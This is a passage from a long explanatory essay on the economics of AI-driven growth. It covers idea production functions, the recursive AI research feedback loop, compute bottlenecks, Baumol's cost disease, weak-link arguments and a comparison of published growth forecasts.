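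Historians choose cases they have heard of, which are mostly inventions that succeeded. Potter notes that people rarely write down the history of lesser inventions, and nobody can list the useful ones that no one has yet thought of. Even if thousands of devices as simple as the flying shuttle had yet to be invented, the historical record would look much as it does now. Famous inventions also had unusually many people working on them, so studying them exaggerates how reliably an invention arrives once its parts exist.

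Hindsight can make us underestimate or overestimate what an invention needed. A finished invention can look so simple that earlier people seem foolish for missing it, when they may have tried it and found that it broke. Whatever came just before an invention can also look like a prerequisite, even if another route would have worked. In another post on The Roots of Progress, about standards of evidence for such questions, Crawford asks for more precision. "The bicycle" could mean Drais's wooden machine or Starley's metal one, and whether medieval carpenters could have built it depends on which is meant.

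Crawford's list of explanations has a related weakness. A reader of his later essay objected that if social conditions can account for any delay, no case could count against the theory. An explanation is more convincing when it also predicts something besides the delay it was meant to explain. Allen's explanation, for example, predicts that Newcomen's engine would spread first to places with cheap coal, and it largely did.

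Like the evidence from prehistory, these cases involve only human minds, so they cannot show what a large increase in intelligence would have done. They are more useful for identifying work that a much more intelligent machine would still have to do, such as separating the uranium or finding a mould that produced enough penicillin.

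## Whether more research effort outruns harder problems

Machines could increase the amount of research far beyond anything in those histories. But researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, so the pace of technological progress depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. Economists have a simple formula for comparing the two and most of a century of data to use with it.

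### The idea production function

The formula is called an idea production function:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, measured as total factor productivity, and S is research effort. θ is a constant that scales the formula to match observed growth.

λ describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling their number doubles the growth rate. If it is 0.75, doubling their number multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.7, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work.

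β describes how quickly research gets harder as technology improves. If β is 0, it never gets harder, and a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing by the same percentage for ever. If β is 1, the same researchers produce half the growth rate each time technology doubles. If β is 3, they produce an eighth.

Research productivity is the growth rate of technology divided by research effort, S. When β is above zero, research productivity falls as technology advances, so steady growth takes more and more research. In the long run, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. If λ is 1 and β is 3, effort has to grow by 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1% a year.

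### How much harder research has become

Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity in several industries and in the whole American economy. They divided research spending by the wages of university graduates to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

Their best-known case is computer chips. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law, while research effort rose 18-fold. Since the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its starting level, halving about every ten years. The size of the fall depends on which spending one counts. It ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold across the industry and is about 350-fold for Intel alone.

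In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while total factor productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41. This measure of effort is broad, since it includes money spent on making music, books and films, but Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in almost every area they studied. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. It had risen in the decade before 1985, though, so research in a field can become easier for a while before it gets harder.

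β varies widely between fields. It is 3.4 for the whole economy and 3.8 or 6.3 for soybeans, depending on which research is counted, but only 0.2 for chips. The figure for chips is low because they became roughly 3 million times denser while their research productivity fell 18-fold, whereas technology as a whole improved only a few times over while its research productivity fell 41-fold.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to calling this "harder". Doubling the density of today's chips adds millions of times as many transistors as a doubling did in the early 1970s, so it is not surprising that it takes more people. Each researcher now adds far more transistors than before. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Percentage growth is the more useful measure for the question of transformative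 progress, because the Industrial Revolution was a change in the percentage growth rate.

#### Harder problems or weaker researchers

Part of the decline may come from a fall in researchers' average ability rather than from harder problems. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, note that the share of Americans who work in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most able people were already researchers, the newcomers would have lowered the average. People who left research for other graduate jobs earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that those on the margin were less able. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that average ability in American research fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to university.

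Bloom and colleagues tried to adjust for researchers' talent by using wages, since weaker researchers earn less. But they acknowledge that the average graduate's wage is an imperfect measure if universities now admit less able people than they used to.

Suppose that the number of researchers grows by 3% a year and technology by 1%. With λ at 1, β appears to be 3. But a 49% fall in ability over 57 years is about 1.2% a year. If ability fell at that rate, research effort grew by only 1.8% a year, and β is 1.8. Problems would then be getting harder much more slowly than they appear to when ability is ignored. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that such models predict a long-run growth rate 1.85 times as high when they allow for ability.

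This explanation supports the expectation that machines will speed up research, because every copy of a model is equally able, whereas a company that hires more people eventually has to take weaker candidates.

### A hundredfold rise in research effort

Suppose that technology grows by 1% a year, β is 3 and λ is 1. Machines then multiply research effort by 100, and it stays at the new level. If A is 1 at that point, the growth rate jumps to 100% a year and then falls as A rises, with A³ increasing by 3 every year. After ten years, A³ is 31, so A is about 3.1. Reaching that level at 1% a year would have taken roughly 114 years.

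If λ is 0.75 instead, the hundredfold rise in effort multiplies the growth rate by only about 32 (100^0.75). A³ is then about 10.5 after ten years, a level that would take about 78 years to reach at the old pace.

| Time since the rise | Growth rate, λ = 1 | Progress in years at the old pace | Growth rate, λ = 0.75 | Progress in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 46 | 16% | 22 |
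| 3 years | 10% | 77 | 8% | 45 |
| 10 years | 3.2% | 114 | 3.0% | 78 |
| 33 years | 1.0% | 154 | 1.0% | 116 |

The results are sensitive to β, which nobody knows precisely. With β at 1.8, as in the illustration of falling ability, the λ = 1 case gives about 164 years of progress in the first decade. The 78-year figure is slightly too low, because assuming a lower λ also implies a lower β. If some of the historical decline in research productivity came from researchers duplicating each other's work, less of it came from harder problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that Bloom's team put β at 3.1 with λ at 1, but at 2.4 with λ at 0.75. Using 2.4 raises the 78 years to about 90.

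In every version, the acceleration fades. About 40% of the first decade's progress in the λ = 1 case comes in the first year, and after 33 years technology is growing no faster than it was at the start. So a single jump in research effort produces a temporary burst of progress, however large, but not the lasting rise in pace that transformative progress requires. To hold growth at 10% a year with these values, research effort would have to keep growing by 30% a year. Human research effort cannot grow that fast, but the rate could be quite modest for machines.

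The example also assumes that only research effort is scarce. This matters because S in the historical data is a sum of money, some of which paid for laboratory equipment and materials. When S rose, the amount of equipment usually rose too. Economists estimated β from those increases, so a hundredfold rise in thinking alone would probably achieve less than their estimates imply.

### The case for a century in a decade

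*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, uses the same formula to support its forecast of a century of progress in under ten years. It sets λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, and starts from when AI systems contribute as much research effort as all human researchers together.

On those numbers, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year. Making technology advance ten times as fast initially takes about 21.5 times the effort. Effort must then grow 40% a year to maintain that pace as problems get harder, which multiplies it about 29-fold over ten years. Together, the two factors multiply effort by about 620.

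They think AI could easily exceed this. Human research effort grows by at most about 4% a year. In 2025, they estimated that the computing needed to run a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing available was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, those trends would multiply the number of AI researchers by 25 every year.

In their conservative scenario, a shortage of electrical power rules out larger training runs, AI does not speed up its own improvement, and AI research effort grows only fivefold a year. Even so, that effort would grow about ten-million-fold over a decade, which they calculate would bring more than 300 years of progress.

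MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research also needs experiments and equipment, but give several reasons why a century's worth of progress would still happen in a decade. Machines could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on choosing the most informative experiments. People would have strong reasons to build more laboratories. And the overall pace is an average across fields, so it could be very high even if medicine and particle physics made no progress.

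The last of these reasons depends on what counts as technological progress. They define it very broadly, including scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances, but they take λ and β from data on total factor productivity, in which a century of progress in pure mathematics might barely register. Such progress also wouldn't feel like a century's worth to someone hoping for new medicines and power stations.

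The most serious challenge to MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument may be one they raise in a footnote. Their formula assumes that each tenfold rise in research effort multiplies the growth rate by the same factor. But extra researchers may add less and less, because they run out of work that can be done in parallel and have to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. They tried a version in which growth depends on the logarithm of effort. Ten million times the effort then raises growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, which is only 13 times as fast. That is still enough for a century of progress in a decade, but this version leaves out the fact that problems get harder. When they include that, they write, the case "no longer seems clear".

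Nobody can check which version is right, because research effort has never risen anywhere near ten million-fold. In the American data, it rose 23-fold over several decades.

### The feedback loop in AI research

So far, research effort has been an outside input to the formula. In AI research, it could depend on the formula's own output, because better AI software supplies more or better researchers, who improve the software again. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this loop would speed up or die out. The paper has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and several people who work at OpenAI or Anthropic.

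In one scenario, AI does all AI research and the amount of computing is fixed. If software that is twice as good supplies twice the research effort, S rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so whether growth speeds up depends on whether λ is larger than β. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each improvement comes sooner than the last. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays the same, and if it is below 1, the pace slows.

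The table shows how much difference r makes if λ is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues think software improvements have been doubling the efficiency of AI training at roughly that pace.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.1 months | 14.8 months | Never |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | Never |
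| 1.2 | 4.0 months | 2.8 months | About 3 years |
| 1.9 | 3.2 months | 1.2 months | Just over 1 year |

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold. But the 90% ranges are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of the three areas the data are compatible with a loop that dies out. Experiments seem necessary to settle the question, as the title of Ho and Whitfill's article, *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, suggests.

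Chan and colleagues average the three areas to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, which take about a year and a half, AI progress is ten times as fast as it is today.

A λ of 1.40 is surprising because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, with no loss to duplicated work. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take closer to two years, a small change compared with the uncertainty about r.

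The true r may be lower than these estimates. AI companies were rapidly buying more computing power throughout the period, and some software ideas work well only at large scale. Some of the apparent progress from research may therefore have come from added computing power, which the loop would not have. Ho and Whitfill also counted researchers by how many people published papers in each area, which is a rough measure because many researchers never publish.

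On the other hand, most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better ways of using tools. The calculation also treats better software as only adding more researchers of the same quality. If one brilliant researcher can do what any number of mediocre ones cannot, the calculation undervalues gains in ability.

Chan and colleagues roughly estimate how large the automated workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses something like 500,000 on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. That is equivalent to about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level models cost no more to run than today's. The leading companies employ thousands. To show that numbers matter, Chan and colleagues ask readers to imagine how much AI progress would slow with a tenth as many human researchers.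 It would probably slow a great deal, but this does not show that ten times as many would speed it up as much. The extra researchers might add little if the other resources they need are already fully used.

### Whether computing power is the limit

AI researchers need computing power because they have to test their ideas by training models. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far researchers' thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, a company can largely make up for limited computing power with more thinking, but if it is below 1, computing power limits progress however much thinking the company adds.

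They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek divided their money between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies shifted heavily towards it, as one would expect if each could replace the other. This gives a σ of 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments near the size of each company's leading model instead of the raw amount of computing, because a company with a larger model may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about it. By that measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to staff, but the companies still spent a growing share of their money on them. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thought is worth nothing without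 extra experiments.

If σ is above 1, an explosion still depends on r. If it is below 1, an explosion requires β below zero, meaning discoveries get easier as software improves. But then a fixed number of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Both use only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and some of the wage figures are guesses. There were also no figures for how much computing most of the companies used for research, so both estimates rely on the assumption that it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The second estimate depends especially heavily on that assumption.

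Better evidence on whether small experiments show what will work in large models would settle the matter. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small models, and a large workforce of machines might find ways to predict more. But an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one, and only the AI companies have the data to show how often that happens.

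Training time could also limit progress, even with plenty of computing power. Training a leading model can take three months or more, but in the central calculation by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about two weeks. Unless training became much shorter, the later doublings would have to come from improving existing models, and nobody knows how far those improvements can go.

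### How much AI research has sped up so far

AI companies have published fast-rising figures for how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic says AI wrote a few per cent of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. It also says the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made those ratings, and no outsider appears to have checked them.

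Both measure how much work people have handed over, not how much faster the research goes. A company could have machines write all of its code and wait just as long for training runs to finish, or for someone to decide what to try next. The machines also still fail at some of the work. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 cannot complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can finish in hours or days.

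METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks AI can do by how long they take a skilled person. That length doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If this faster pace continued, AI would be able to do research projects that would take a skilled person several months by mid-2028. That is far beyond what METR can measure, and it warned in May 2026 that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The faster pace also does not show that the feedback loop has begun, since companies were also spending far more on computing and staff.

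In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues address the loop more directly, asking when AI could keep speeding up its own progress without more human staff or computing. According to Chan and colleagues, the productivity gains so far have not reached that point, but those from newer systems are probably approaching it. To know for certain, outsiders would need to see how AI companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this.

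### Why an explosion in software might not spread

Suppose the loop does work, and AI software improves many thousandfold before reaching some physical limit. The same formula can give a rough idea of the effect on everything else. In the earlier example, with β at 3 and λ at 1, a hundredfold rise in research effort produced about 114 years of progress in a decade. A millionfold rise would produce about 420 years, less than four times as much, because each further tenfold increase in effort adds only about 77 years.

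420 years in a decade would still be transformative. If the formula held for such large numbers and research effort were all that mattered, an explosion in software would carry over to technology in general. Anyone who doubts this has to say what the formula leaves out.

It leaves out that the feedback loop exists only in AI. An improved model can start work on its successor almost immediately, but a better battery can't do research, so battery research would speed up only as long as AI kept supplying more effort. The values of r reflect this difference. In AI software r may be between 1.2 and 1.9, but for the economy as a whole it is only about 0.3, taking λ as 1 and β as 3.4. The comparison is loose, because the economy-wide figure counts equipment as part of research effort and most AI estimates do not. But counting equipment should raise r, so the gap is probably real.

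"Better software" also means different things in the two settings. In AI research, a model that needs 1/500 as much computing power to run is a 500-fold improvement, because a company can run 500 times as many copies on the same computers. The extra copies would be no better at chemistry than the original, so they would help a chemist most where her work can be split into many separate thinking tasks.

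Models could also become much better at AI research without becoming equally good at other research. AI gets slower and more expensive feedback in biology than in programming or mathematics. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general. If Robin Hanson is right that intelligence is mostly a large library of skills, this unevenness could last a long time.

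During the intelligence explosion, AI research and other research would compete for the same computers. The calculations of r assume that AI research gets all the computing it can use, so every copy of the AI working on fusion or malaria instead would slow AI progress a little. A company racing to build the best model might put off other research while its own software was improving quickly. That would only delay the benefits, perhaps not by much, since the company could assign the improved AI researchers to other problems afterwards.

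Those researchers would then meet the obstacles outside computing. Chan and colleagues expect that an intelligence explosion could bring cures and new technologies forward by years or decades, but they concede that even generally superhuman systems "may not significantly accelerate technological progress", because it takes time to run scientific experiments, create supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulation. This concession does little to weaken their case that governments should treat an intelligence explosion as an urgent priority, since most of the dangers they describe, such as hacking and the loss of human control, would need little besides software.

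## Other inputs that limit growth

Supply chains, experiments and regulators could slow technological progress even after an explosion in AI software. Economists study a similar problem in the whole economy. When one input becomes extremely plentiful and the others stay scarce, how much more people can produce depends heavily on how easily the plentiful input can replace the scarce ones.

### How easily one input replaces another

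The elasticity of substitution, σ, came up earlier as a measure of whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. More exactly, it is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If ovens become 10% cheaper relative to bakers' wages, and a bakery responds by using 5% more oven per baker, σ is about 0.5. The bakery's spending on ovens then falls relative to its spending on bakers. Whenever σ is below 1, an input that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of spending.

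Economists often treat the economy as a large number of tasks and apply the same idea to them:

Y = (Σ w × x^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Y is output compared with today, w is each task's share of spending today, and x is how much of the task gets done compared with today. Suppose that machines do 90% of tasks a thousand times faster and the other 10% do not change. With σ at 0.5, both exponents are −1, so

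Y = 1 / (0.9/1,000 + 0.1/1) = 1/0.1009 ≈ 9.9

Faster machines would shrink the first term towards zero, but the second would stay at 0.1, so output could never exceed 10 times today's. With σ at 1, the formula becomes a product, 1,000^0.9 × 1^0.1, and output rises to about 500 times today's.

The remaining 10% of tasks might not stay the same, though, because people whose work machines had taken over could move into them. If people were spread evenly across all the tasks at first, ten times as many would then be doing the remaining ones.

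| σ | Output if the other 10% does not change | Limit with infinitely fast machines | Output if everyone moves to the other 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 9.9 times | 10 times | 92 times |
| 0.7 | 88 times | 215 times | 325 times |
| 1 | 501 times | None | 631 times |

The last column is optimistic, since an accountant cannot quickly become a surgeon. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) face the same choice in *GATE*, a model of AI automation that can let workers move freely between tasks or not at all. By default, they let workers move freely, which they acknowledge may make AI's effects look too fast.

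With the same machines, output could therefore rise less than threefold or more than 500-fold, depending on σ, which economists have measured poorly. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets σ at 0.3. It infers this value from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, most of which fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and argues that the figure for individual tasks must be lower. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5, a value originally from a study of three broad groups of occupations, and notes that other estimates are above 1. The economist Charles Jones is an author of both papers. In the example, using 0.5 instead of 0.3 changes the result almost fourfold.

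All these estimates come from periods when machines improved much less than a thousandfold. Firms also find more ways around a scarce input when they have longer to redesign their products, so σ may be higher over decades than over a few years.

### Cost disease

A string quartet takes four musicians about as long to play as it did in Beethoven's time. Their pay still has to keep up with what they could earn in other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods. The economist William Baumol described this problem, now known as Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s.

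Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's cost disease to AI in 2017. As machines make some things very cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on everything else, and the whole economy's growth comes to depend on what machines have not improved. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Aghion, Jones and Jones found that AI could in principle cause explosive growth by replacing people in research, but that hard-to-improve sectors would still limit growth.

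Suppose people spend half their money on goods and half on care, and always want the same amount of care per unit of goods. Productivity in making goods rises by 10% a year, while productivity in care never changes. The economy grows by about 5% in the first year. After ten years, goods have become so cheap that they make up just over a quarter of spending, and growth has fallen below 3%. After thirty years, growth is about 0.5%, even though productivity in making goods still rises by 10% a year.

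Computers seem to fit this pattern. Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), points out that the computer on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. In his paper with Tonetti, he reports that the share of American business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%. A σ below 1 would produce such a fall.

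Cost disease is weaker when machines keep moving into new tasks. According to *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), better machines reduce capital's share of income, while the spread of machines to more tasks raises it. In its model, the spread is the stronger effect when tasks are complements. Jones and Tonetti find something similar in the historical record. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but their existing kinds of machines had improved just as quickly, total factor productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023.

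So how quickly machines take over new tasks matters more than how much they improve at the tasks they already do. In the slides for a January 2026 talk, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines take over about 2% of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, people would still do half of today's remaining tasks after 34 years. They got this figure, which they call a "heroic measurement", by questioning ChatGPT's research tool, and they plan to improve on it.

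If AI continues this pattern, they project that growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that growth reaches only 13% by 2040 even in their fastest case. It expects at least 30% by then because it expects machines to take over tasks sooner. Neither side has much evidence, because no general-purpose machine has ever spread through an economy's tasks nearly that fast.

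### Weak links in discovery

In 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. The thousands of parts that worked could not make up for it. The economist Michael Kremer named his 1993 "O-ring theory" after the accident. The theory covers products that need every step to go well. Charles Jones calls the steps that hold back the rest "weak links."

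Many discoveries work like this too. Jayatunga and colleagues found that AI-discovered drugs had success rates of 88% in phase 1 and 40% in phase 2, which gives a drug a 35% chance of passing both trials. If chemists could ensure that every drug passed phase 1, that chance would rise only to 40%. Doubling the phase 2 success rate would raise the chance to 70%, but chemists lack the data to choose targets that well.

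Benjamin Jones remarked, when he reviewed a report that considered whether AI could bring growth of 30% a year, that the better technologies get, the more people are "left struggling with what those technologies don't do" (quoted in Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*).

In Korinek and colleagues' model, physical tasks hold research back. They were surprised that, even in their most extreme scenario, AI adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030 through new ideas. They think this is probably a lower bound, because the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. Four years is also a short time for a discovery to reach the economy.

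Bottlenecks attract effort because they hold up everything else. If drug companies had thousands of safe molecules but lacked the right targets for them, they would move people, money and machines to finding those targets. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided automation spreads fast enough.

Research also differs from a shuttle launch in that one success can make up for many failures. If five drugs for the same disease each have a 35% chance of working, and their chances are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one works. More intelligence could supply more candidates. But if all five act on the same wrong protein, they will all fail, so a mistake shared by every attempt can still be a weak link.

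### The case for 4 to 5% growth

Some people who expect very powerful AI still expect fairly modest growth. Ben Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Alex Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. But in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, but stress that it is not a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous.

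They recommend thinking about how rich people will be before thinking about growth rates. If Americans are twice as rich in 15 years, growth will have averaged 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Growth would probably rise gradually. If it stayed at 2% for the first five of those 15 years, it would have to average about 6% for the next ten just to double incomes.

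Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion with ordinary-looking numbers. They think such models quietly assume five things, all of which would have to be true:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of turning to messy jobs, human company or things that need scarce materials.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
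- Cyberattacks that use AI do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so technology itself grows explosively.

If each of the five assumptions had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be 17%. They are probably not independent, since machines good enough to automate the whole economy would very likely also be good at research. The second assumption seems the weakest, because it depends on what people want as well as what machines can do. For example, a parent may pay for a human teacher even if a machine teaches better.

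Moll and Imas have also bet that American economic growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. That is a much safer prediction than the one they argue for, because they would still win the bet if growth reached 12%, even though their argument would be wrong.

### If machines can do every task

The weak-link arguments all depend on some essential work being left for people. If machines could do every task, the 10% in the worked example would disappear, and output would rise a thousandfold whatever the value of σ.

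When tasks are complements, automating the last few raises output far more than automating the early ones. With σ at 0.5 and the same thousandfold speed-up, automating 90% of tasks multiplies output by 9.9, 99% by 91, and 100% by 1,000. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use this property in *Explosive growth from AI automation* to answer the objection that automation will be too gradual to cause explosive growth. They argue that even a steady pace of automation would make growth accelerate. Sceptics could cite the same figures, since failing to automate the last 1% of tasks would keep output below a tenth of what full automation would produce.

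Full automation would also remove the reason investment normally brings diminishing returns. A workshop that buys a second lathe for its only machinist gains much less than it did from the first, because he cannot run both. Discover's *AI Will Drive Explosive Growth in the Global Economy* explains that people can invest in more power stations, computers and factories, but the supply of labour depends on births and immigration. If robots could do the machinist's job, a firm could buy workers as easily as lathes, and robots could build more robots.

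How fast that happens depends on what robots cost. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 and does $50,000 of work a year, its owner spends half of that on new robots, and a tenth of all robots wear out each year. The number of robots then grows by 40% a year and doubles about every two years. If the same robot costs $250,000, new robots only replace those that wear out, and the number does not grow. A machine able to do every task might well design a cheaper robot, but the owner would have to wait for someone to build it.

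Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled full automation in 2024. According to Cunningham's summary in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), growth in their model reaches about 18% a year if machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages fall by about 85%, because nobody would pay a person more than a machine costs for the same job.

Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth, roughly ten times today's rate, is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but they think nobody should be very confident of it. On that condition, they gave it about even odds of happening by 2100, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026).

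Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the GATE model can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. The worked example shows roughly how. If machines take over 30% of tasks, and everyone who did them moves to the other 70%, output about doubles with σ at 0.5. A doubling spread over four years is 19% growth a year, but over twenty years it is less than 4%. The growth rate therefore depends heavily on the model's assumption that people will build computers and move between jobs very quickly. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, has said he does not personally expect average growth of 30% in the United States over the next ten years.

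#### What full automation adds to intelligence

Full automation is a good answer to the argument from weak links, but besides intelligence it requires robots that can wire a house, repair a pump and lift a patient for less than a worker's wage. Those robots need energy and materials. An economy that grew by 30% a year would be almost 14 times as large after a decade, and it would need almost 14 times as much energy unless it used energy more efficiently.

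Erdil and Besiroglu discuss land, energy, capital and regulation as possible limits. If one of them cannot grow with the rest, it becomes the new bottleneck, and the outcome again depends on σ, this time for materials or land instead of labour. Some of these limits would be less strict than they appear because substitutes exist. Electricians can use aluminium where copper is too expensive, and solar panels can go on land unsuitable for farming. A legal requirement that a person approve each new building would be harder to get around with technology.

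Sam Altman's plan to have a million robots build the rest is a version of this argument. The argument may be right, but it is about the cost of robots, how quickly they can build one another and whether governments will let them.

### Forecasts of growth after advanced AI

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that published forecasts of extra growth from AI range from 0.1% to 30% a year, and calculates that the gap between the two comes to nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

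The lowest estimate in Cunningham's collection is by the economist Daron Acemoglu. He took a study in which AI could help with 20% of American work tasks and assumed that firms would find it profitable for 23% of those within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. In his estimate, AI saves about 27% of the labour cost of each of these tasks, and labour is only part of the total cost, so total factor productivity rises by about 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07% a year. Goldman Sachs expected about 1.5 points of extra growth a year because it assumed that AI would be useful for far more of the economy.

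The heads and staff of AI companies often give much higher figures. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, who suggested growth of 10 to 15% a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advised preparing for the economy to double during the 2030s. They take Douglas to mean growth of 100% a year.

These forecasters have different technologies in mind. Acemoglu's calculation is about tools that help with a small share of tasks, while Amodei imagines machines better than Nobel Prize winners. Cunningham therefore thinks forecasters disagree mostly about how capable AI will become and largely agree on the economics.

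Karger and colleagues, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, tested this by asking all respondents about the same hypothetical AI. In their "rapid" scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, completes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. It does all this as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Respondents forecast American growth for 2045 to 2049, assuming this scenario had come true.

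The median economist said 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% without that assumption. AI experts, who worked at AI companies or on AI policy, said 5.3%. Forecasters with a record of accuracy said 4.0%, and the public said 4.5%. Karger and colleagues found that most of the differences between experts came from beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how fast AI would progress.

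Each conclusion may be right about different people. As Cunningham points out, published forecasts often assume very different machines, but forecasters still disagree when they all assume the same one. The AI experts' median was much closer to the economists' than to the well-known double-digit forecasts of some of their colleagues. The sample was small, though, with 69 economists and 52 AI experts, and people willing to spend about eight hours on a survey may not be typical of either group.

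Anthropic's economic research institute has published three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, who attach no probabilities to them. By 2030, GDP is higher than it would have been without AI, by 1.6% in the modest scenario, 8.3% in the substantial one and 32% in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly a fifth of people in cognitive occupations are unemployed. None of the scenarios includes rapid advances in robotics. The researchers also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers were close to the substantial scenario.

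Moll and Imas's claim that all five of their assumptions must hold seems too strong for a single year of double-digit growth. The extreme scenario reaches that rate with almost no help from faster research, because machines quickly take over work that people do now. Such growth cannot last forever, since there is only so much work to take over.

| Forecast or scenario | What it assumes about AI | Growth |
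|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years | 0.07 points a year extra |
| Goldman Sachs | Businesses adopt it widely | 1.5 points a year extra |
| Jones and Tonetti, slower case | Continues past automation | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Economists in the survey | Surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 | 3.5% a year in 2045–49 |
| AI experts in the survey | The same | 5.3% a year in 2045–49 |
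| Moll and Imas | Capabilities explode | 4–5% a year for 10 to 15 years |
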